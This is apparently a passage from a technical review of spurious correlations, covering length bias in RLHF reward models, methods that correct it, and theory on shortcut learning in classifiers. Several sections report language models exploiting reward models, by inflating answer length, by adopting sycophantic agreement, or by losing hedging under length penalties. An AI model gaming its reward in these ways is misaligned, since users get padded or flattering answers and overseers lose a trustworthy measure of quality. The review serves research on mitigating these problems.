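new probability of an answer  ∝  old probability · exp( f(answer) / β )
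```

Suppose each extra token (a word or part of a word) adds w to the score, and answer lengths follow a normal distribution with variance v, independently of the rest of the score. The average length then rises by w·v/β. With w = 0.001, a 100-token difference between two otherwise equal answers raises the predicted chance that the longer one is preferred from 50% to only 52.5%, which would hardly affect the reward model's measured accuracy. But with the same w, if lengths have a standard deviation of 80 tokens and β = 0.1, the average answer grows by 64 tokens.

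In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that reinforcement learning made answers much longer in three settings, and that reward rose largely for this reason. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting models. This also casts doubt on the evaluations, since a judge who favours long answers would report an improvement even if the answers were only longer.

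A language model's answers can improve without getting longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning raised the average answer length of the language model Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. With a reward rescaled to discourage unnecessary length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

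### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Liu and colleagues' causal graph separates a signal S, which depends on the prompt and both answers, from artefacts B, such as length and bold type, which depend only on the answers. They want the choice Y to depend only on the signal, which implies Y ⟂ B | S. They also derive that Y is independent of B given the two answers, but this doesn't help with length, because fixing the answers also fixes their lengths, and a constant is independent of any variable.

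Liu and colleagues changed the data by borrowing answers from other prompts. They labelled a prompt's own answer as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as a tie. Each original pair yielded 14 new ones. In many of the new pairs, a long answer loses because it answers the wrong question. Liu and colleagues took a random half of the new pairs and kept those that an ordinary reward model predicted badly. Adding these to the original pairs gave 2.4 million training examples.

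They then used each reward model to choose training pairs for DPO. The table shows how often a judge preferred each resulting language model's answers to GPT-4's, with and without a statistical adjustment for length. ODIN is an earlier method that learns separate scores for length and quality.

| Reward model | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
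| Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
| RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| RRM without ties | 1,722 | 43.2% | 51.7% |

RRM shortened the answers by 29% and slightly raised the unadjusted win rate. The ties made almost no difference. RRM also raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on the test's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

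According to Proposition 3.2 in the paper, training on the enlarged dataset leaves no causal arrow from the artefact to the label. The proof relies on how the new pairs were constructed and doesn't derive the optimal reward model. The original pairs keep their labels, and no new pair compares two of a prompt's own answers. When both answers fit the prompt, the optimal classifier with unlimited data would therefore make the same predictions as before and use length just as much. The improvement must come from how real networks generalise from off-topic answers to relevant ones.

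Moya and colleagues instead create ties, which are pairs of relevant answers that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature, and pick each winner at random. In their linear model, ties reduce the weight on that feature. If a quarter of the training pairs are ties and the feature has the same variance in them as in the other pairs, the weight falls by at least a quarter. If the share of ties is the same but the feature's variance is five times as large in them as in the other pairs, the weight falls by at least 62.5%.

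They tested this on invented hotels, where price, distance and rating mattered and features such as lobby size were spurious. When the spurious correlations were reversed, training on ties raised a language model's accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7%, with no loss on data like the training set. In real preference data, somebody has to judge which answers are equally good. The method can't improve on that judgement, according to a discussion of *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

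A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), considers which ties to use. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. Choosing ties with a large score difference, or a large estimated effect on the spurious weight, gave reductions similar to those from random selection but used fewer ties.

### Rewriting one quality at a time

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) divide an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, and spurious ones, such as length. They assume that true quality depends only on the prompt and the causal attributes, and that this relation would stay the same with different raters or writers, while correlations with spurious attributes may change.

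Crome uses a language model to list the causal attributes and rewrite answers so that one attribute gets better or worse. The reward model is trained to score the better version higher. Added detail tends to make an answer longer, so these pairs could teach the reward model to reward length. To counter this, Crome shows some of the same pairs with an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties. The aim is a score that depends only on the causal attributes, without anyone having to list the spurious ones.

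For reward models that were built on the language model Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly, RewardBench accuracy was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers to a prompt, GPT-4 preferred the Crome model's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%. These results cover many kinds of error, so they don't show how much of the gain came from ignoring length.

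Crome's theorem covers an idealised case in which every attribute is either present or absent, the true reward is a simple polynomial of the causal attributes, and each rewrite is a perfect counterfactual. In this case, regression that favours few nonzero weights approximately recovers the true weights, and its error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. But the theorem also assumes that causal attributes never affect spurious ones, which excludes the arrow S → B. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when good content makes an answer longer.

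### Penalties and split representations

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the independence tests from the product and film reviews. Their causal graph has an arrow from length to the rater's choice. They group answers by length and use the maximum mean discrepancy to make the reward model's scores have the same distribution in every group, which enforces marginal independence. A second version does this separately for chosen and rejected answers. They acknowledge that, on their graph, marginal independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. They prove nothing about the optimal reward model.

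Requiring scores to be marginally independent of length is too strict if good content takes more words. Even a reward model that ignores length will give long answers higher scores on average, and, as with fur colour, a penalty enforcing independence would push it to undervalue the content. In Wang and colleagues' length experiment, stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. Both versions of the independence penalty gave a better balance of quality and length than an explicit length penalty.

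Their experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, shows the difference between the two versions more clearly. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of the pairs and to the rejected one in the rest. After reinforcement learning, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts when trained with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty. This fits the theory. The researchers placed the phrase based on the label, so conditioning on the label blocks the path from the phrase to the rest of the answer.

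In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to correct for bias without specifying the bias feature. They split the representation into a part that determines the score and a part that should hold irrelevant features. An adversary tries to predict the rater's choice from the irrelevant part, and training makes this harder. They aim for a score independent of the irrelevant features, but the paper doesn't prove that the optimum of the training objective achieves this. If length predicts the choice, the adversary pushes length out of the irrelevant part, and the training objective rewards keeping it in the part that determines the score.

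The method nevertheless worked well on mathematics problems. Its average score hardly changed with solution length, while the other reward models scored longer solutions lower. A language model trained with it reached 74.0% accuracy on problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% when trained with an ordinary reward model and 66.9% before reinforcement learning. With another reward model, accuracy fell to 48.0% as the predicted reward diverged from the true one.

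*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding answers from which a decoder can reconstruct the prompt. Its causal graph assumes that artefacts are independent of the prompt's intent, and its theorems show that, under this assumption, the decoder's output is nearly independent of the artefacts. The theorems don't cover the optimal reward model, and the assumption fits length poorly because some questions need longer answers than others. With this method, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder scored original answers above stylistic rewrites up to 87.7% of the time, but was close to chance at telling chosen answers from rejected ones.

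### When shorter answers are worse

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one bias can make a language model exploit another. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended TriviaQA questions fell from 56% to 41% while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels.

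Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging. Stating doubt takes extra words, but a reader may need them. However, the experiment used fixed penalties instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. The strongest of these may have overcorrected, so the result is better evidence against heavy length penalties than against reward models that ignore padding.

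A correction can also look successful on average and still be wrong for individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that removes the trend between length and score. Across all the answers in one benchmark, it reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models gave longer answers lower scores after the correction. Corrections may not transfer to new data either. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction raised one reward model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44 when applied to data unlike those used to fit it.

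Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a real improvement from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof keeps the benchmark and reward model the same and varies only the starting language model. After training, quality rises in some cases and falls in others, with or without a change in another bias. The benchmark can't detect these differences because it doesn't contain the answers that the trained language models will write. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such side effects.

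They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a language model or select its answers, then measuring quality together with length, confidence and sycophancy. A length penalty could favour sycophancy if sycophantic answers tend to be shorter. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. However, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant increase in sycophancy in their own training experiment.

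## A logic puzzle with an easy cue: why trained networks use features the optimal classifier ignores

If a photograph shows the signal perfectly and the signal determines the label, the optimal classifier ignores the bias feature, but trained networks often use it anyway. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that several standard benchmarks meet both conditions. For example, hair colour determines whether a person in a photograph is blond, yet networks trained on this task also rely on the person's sex.

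The training distribution alone determines the optimal classifier. What a network learns also depends on the number of examples, the loss, the optimizer and when training stops.

### Exclusive-or with a cue

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a task in which the signal consists of two inputs that mean nothing separately:

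```
S₁, S₂ = +1 or −1, independent coin flips
Y      = −S₁·S₂        (+1 if they differ, −1 if they match)
B      = Y with probability 1 − λ, otherwise −Y
X      = (S₁, S₂, B, and d − 3 further coin flips)
```

The label Y is the exclusive-or of S₁ and S₂. Neither is correlated with Y on its own, but B predicts Y correctly most of the time. The optimal classifier outputs −S₁·S₂, which is always right, and it ignores B however small λ is.

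The network has two layers:

```
f(X) = average over all units of  a · max(0, w·X)
```

Each unit has its own weights w and output weight a. Four units are enough to compute the exclusive-or exactly, because it equals ½(|S₁ − S₂| − |S₁ + S₂|) and each absolute value takes two units. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly draws a batch of examples and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss. Every batch is new, so the network can't succeed by memorising examples.

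The theorem assumes small initial weights, large batches, a suitable number of units, and λ much smaller than 1/log d. After about log(d)/η steps, where η is the step size, the network is very likely to be right on almost all examples where B agrees with the label and wrong on almost all the others. Without B, a network of this kind would learn the exclusive-or in about the same number of steps.

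The condition on λ is strict. With d = 1,000 inputs, 1/log d is about 0.14, and λ has to be well below that and keep shrinking as d grows. The theorem also covers the network at only one point in training, so the network might still learn the exclusive-or later.

### How the cue suppresses the signal

At the start of training, every unit's weight on B gets a direct push because B agrees with the label on most examples. The weights on S₁ and S₂ grow only through examples where those two inputs determine whether w·X is above zero. The many irrelevant inputs usually determine this instead, so the early push on the S₁ and S₂ weights is weaker by a factor of roughly √d, or 100 for 10,000 inputs.

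Later, the loss itself gets in the way. Under the usual logistic loss, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Suppose λ is 1% and the network uses only B, giving probability c to the label that B suggests. All examples pull towards the exclusive-or, but the exceptions pull against the use of B:

| c | Pull from the 99% | Pull from the exceptions | Total pull towards the exclusive-or | Net pull towards B |
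|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 95% | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0 |

By the time the network's confidence in B matches B's true reliability, the pull towards the exclusive-or is 25 times weaker than at the start. The theorem requires a very small λ so that, throughout the period it covers, the network's confidence stays below that reliability and the weight on B keeps growing.

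If λ is fixed, the network can reach the balance, and the exclusive-or may then catch up. In simulations with 100 inputs and a less reliable cue, several units picked up the exclusive-or after about 500 steps, while others kept using B. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers only an idealised single unit, in which the signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. In this model, rarer exceptions make learning the signal much slower but don't prevent it.

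The result is for two-layer networks with binary inputs, one signal and one cue, but the same order of learning appears in less artificial settings. Li and colleagues, who use the "shortcut bias" measure, observed that networks trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly and only later came to rely mainly on shape. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label.

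### The amount of data and the optimiser

Exclusive-or is harder to learn than a single input, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate when a harder feature is worth learning. They treat training as if it minimised the length of a message that describes the classifier and then corrects its predictions:

```
total length = bits to describe the classifier + N · (extra bits per label)
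```

Suppose a cue is right 90% of the time, so that encoding each label takes 0.47 extra bits, and a perfect classifier based on the signal takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one based on the cue. The cue gives the shorter message until there are about 2,100 training examples. On a version of the coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the order this calculation predicts.

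More data can also make the problem worse. Some of their images carried small watermarks that revealed the environment, and therefore how far to trust colour. The watermarks were hard to learn because there were many of them, so networks used them only when data were plentiful. The optimal classifier for this training distribution uses the watermarks, and a larger training set brings the network closer to it.

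The optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into weight changes, can affect which feature a network uses even if the data stay the same. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel whose position always matched the digit, so either feature was enough to classify the training images perfectly. On test images where the pixel pointed to a different digit, networks trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, while those trained with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser, mostly followed the pixel. When the pixel was brighter in training, Muon instead gave better accuracy than SGD on digits without the pixel. The researchers attribute both results to SGD learning the strongest feature first, while Muon learns several at the same rate.

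### A wider margin through fur colour

Longer training doesn't always lead to the classifier that ignores B. Many linear classifiers may separate the training examples perfectly, and gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the one with the largest *margin*, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that the largest-margin classifier gives a spurious feature some weight if that feature separates certain examples by label. These are the examples nearest to the dividing line of the largest-margin classifier that uses the signal alone. Tilting that line slightly towards the spurious feature moves these examples further from the line, and a small enough tilt doesn't bring any other example too close. When the signal is a single number, the condition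 is also necessary.

For example, let S measure how dog-like an animal's shape is, with B = 2 for light fur and −2 for dark fur:

| Training animal | S | B | Score S | Score S + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light dog | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dark dog | 5 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Dark cat | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Light cat | −5 | 2 | −5 | −3 |

A positive score means "dog". Both rules are right every time, but the margin is 1 for S and 3/√2 (about 2.1) for S + B, the largest possible. S + B then fails on a dark dog with S = 1, whose score is −1.

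If the four kinds of animal are equally common, fur colour is uncorrelated with the label. The margin depends on where the examples lie, not on how many there are, so reweighting the animals would not change the final classifier. Reweighting can still help if training stops early, as training usually does.

The condition in the lemma excludes some datasets. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a dataset in which S is always exactly 1 or −1 and every combination with B occurs. All the examples are then equally close to the line and B can't separate them, so the largest-margin classifier ignores B, even if the exceptions are rare.

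Irrelevant inputs can undo this protection. Puli and colleagues added 298 random inputs, made the cue ten times as large as the signal, and let it agree with the label 90% of the time. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but it got less than 40% right on a test set where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the cue for most of the training examples and the random inputs to memorise the exceptions, where the cue and label disagreed. They prove that with enough irrelevant inputs, a large enough cue and few enough exceptions, the largest-margin classifier relies more on the cue than on the signal. This can happen even with fewer weights than training examples.

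Their remedy is a loss that penalises scores for being too high as well as too low, which pushes all examples towards the same score. In their linear model, a classifier that achieves this must ignore the cue. But the proof requires the signal to have the same strength in every example. In the table above, S + B gives every animal a score of 3 or −3, so the same loss would favour the rule that uses fur. Even so, the method reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

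Kumar and colleagues apply their lemma to removing unwanted features from a representation. One method trains a classifier to detect the feature, then deletes the direction the classifier uses. The lemma implies that this classifier may also use part of the signal, in which case the deletion damages the signal. This may partly explain why deleting lexical overlap from language models harmed their accuracy.

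### When removing the feature lowers accuracy

With unlimited data, leaving out a feature that adds no information is harmless. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) show that it can do harm when a model has more weights than training examples. In their setup, several core features exactly determine both the label and the spurious feature. Many sets of weights fit the training data, and Khani and Liang assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

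Their example has three core features and a single training example:

```
truth:             Y = 2·z₁ + 2·z₂ + 2·z₃
spurious feature:  B = z₁ + 2·z₂ − 2·z₃
training example:  z = (1, 0, 0),  B = 1,  Y = 2
```

Without B, the smallest weights that fit the training example give the prediction 2·z₁, and their squares sum to 4. With B, the smallest weights give z₁ + B, and their squares sum to 2. Substituting the formula for B turns this prediction into 2·z₁ + 2·z₂ − 2·z₃. The training example contains no information about z₂ or z₃, but using B happens to give z₂ the right weight and z₃ the wrong one.

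For a new case with z = (1, 1, 0), the truth is 4. The model with B predicts 4, and the model without it predicts 2. For z = (1, 0, 1), the truth is again 4, but the model with B predicts 0 and the other predicts 2. Removing B therefore hurts if deployment cases vary mostly in z₂ and helps if they vary mostly in z₃. (The paper's text and a summary by the Stanford AI Lab have these two cases the wrong way round.)

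Khani and Liang prove that no condition on the joint distribution of B and Y alone, not even independence, can guarantee that removing a spurious feature helps. Removing one spurious feature can also increase the weight on another, from 2/3 to 1 in an example with two such features.

They tested the effect with a small network and 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities. The label was whether the person wore lipstick, and the spurious feature, given to the network as an extra input, was whether the person wore earrings. The table shows average accuracy over 50 runs.

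| Test group | Share of test set | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy also fell from 92.7% to 92.1% on pairs of handwritten digits, and from 90.1% to 89.0% when they masked words such as "gay" and "Muslim" in a test for toxic comments.

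These drops are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. The test sets have the same correlations as the training sets, so a feature that helps a poorly trained network guess would raise test accuracy simply because it is correlated with the label. If the four groups in the table were equally common, removing the earrings input would raise accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. The experiment does show that removal affects the groups unevenly.

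Khani and Liang recover most of the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. The model with the spurious input labels 50,000 more examples, and a second model learns from them without that input. The second model reached 83.2% accuracy on the celebrities overall and 58.7% on those who wore only earrings.

### Generative classifiers

In the exclusive-or task, the network stops learning from examples once it can predict their labels from the cue. A *generative classifier* avoids this because it has a different objective. It learns P(X | Y), the probability of the whole input given each label, and chooses the label with the highest P(X | Y)·P(Y). Since the bird is part of the input, the classifier still has to model it even when the background predicts the label.

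In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built classifiers from standard generative models. For images, they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. They added many samples of noise to a test image, measured how well the model predicted the noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they trained a language model with the label at the start of each passage and chose the label under which the passage was most probable.

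They compared these with ordinary classifiers and three methods for reducing bias. None of the methods could use information about the bias, even to choose hyperparameters. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test data, then accuracy on the worst group or on new settings.

| Task | Ordinary classifier | Best bias-reducing method, hard cases | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
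| Blond hair (sex as the bias feature) | 92.4% / 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 95.2% / 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| Land use in later satellite images, worst region | 51.1% / 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on the hard cases in all five tasks. But its lead was tiny for blond hair, and on toxic comments it lost almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy. The methods it was compared with were also weak, because the researchers trained every classifier from scratch. In the Waterbirds comparison by Jo and colleagues, ordinary training did almost twice as well on the worst group as it did here.

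Several checks support the explanation. On toxic comments, the influence of typical examples faded quickly in the ordinary network but not in the generative one. A network trained to predict both the text and its label, rather than the text *given* the label, had a worst-group accuracy of only about 35%. Larger ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. But the diffusion model used an image encoder that others had trained on more data. Replacing this encoder with a simple one lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, so the original encoder probably accounts for part of the gain there. On the tumour images, the simple encoder did better.

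Li and colleagues also compared simple linear versions of the two approaches. When the signal was very consistent within each label, the generative version put almost no weight on the cue after 16 examples, whereas the ordinary one needed thousands. When they made the signal four times as variable, the generative version did worse on both typical and exceptional cases. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Classifying one image with two possible labels took 200 passes through the diffusion model, which Li and colleagues call impractical.

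A perfect generative classifier would compute P(Y | X) for the training distribution, so it would make the same predictions as the optimal classifier. In the 80/90 example, it would follow fur. A generative classifier can therefore help when training fails to find an optimum that ignores the bias feature, but perfecting it can't help when the optimum uses that feature.

### What a theorem about the optimum promises

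A proof that the optimal classifier ignores B shows that accuracy in training doesn't require B, but a network that is only close to optimal may still use it. In the exclusive-or theorem, as λ goes to zero, the network's overall accuracy on the training distribution approaches 100% even though it gets almost every exception wrong.

How close is close enough? Suppose B and Y each have two values, B disagrees with Y in a share λ of training cases, and in deployment it disagrees half the time. If the classifier's error rate among the exceptions, and among the other cases, is the same in both settings, then

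```
error in deployment  ≤  error on the training distribution / (2λ)
```

In the worst case, all of a classifier's errors are on exceptions. With λ = 1%, a classifier with 1% error on the training distribution could then have 50% error in deployment, the same as a classifier that uses only B. To guarantee at most 5% error in deployment, the error on the training distribution must be no higher than 0.1%. A developer has to measure this error on new examples, because a classifier can make no errors on the examples it trained on, as Puli and colleagues' did. If there are no exceptions, λ is zero and even a perfect score on the training distribution doesn't guarantee a low error in deployment.
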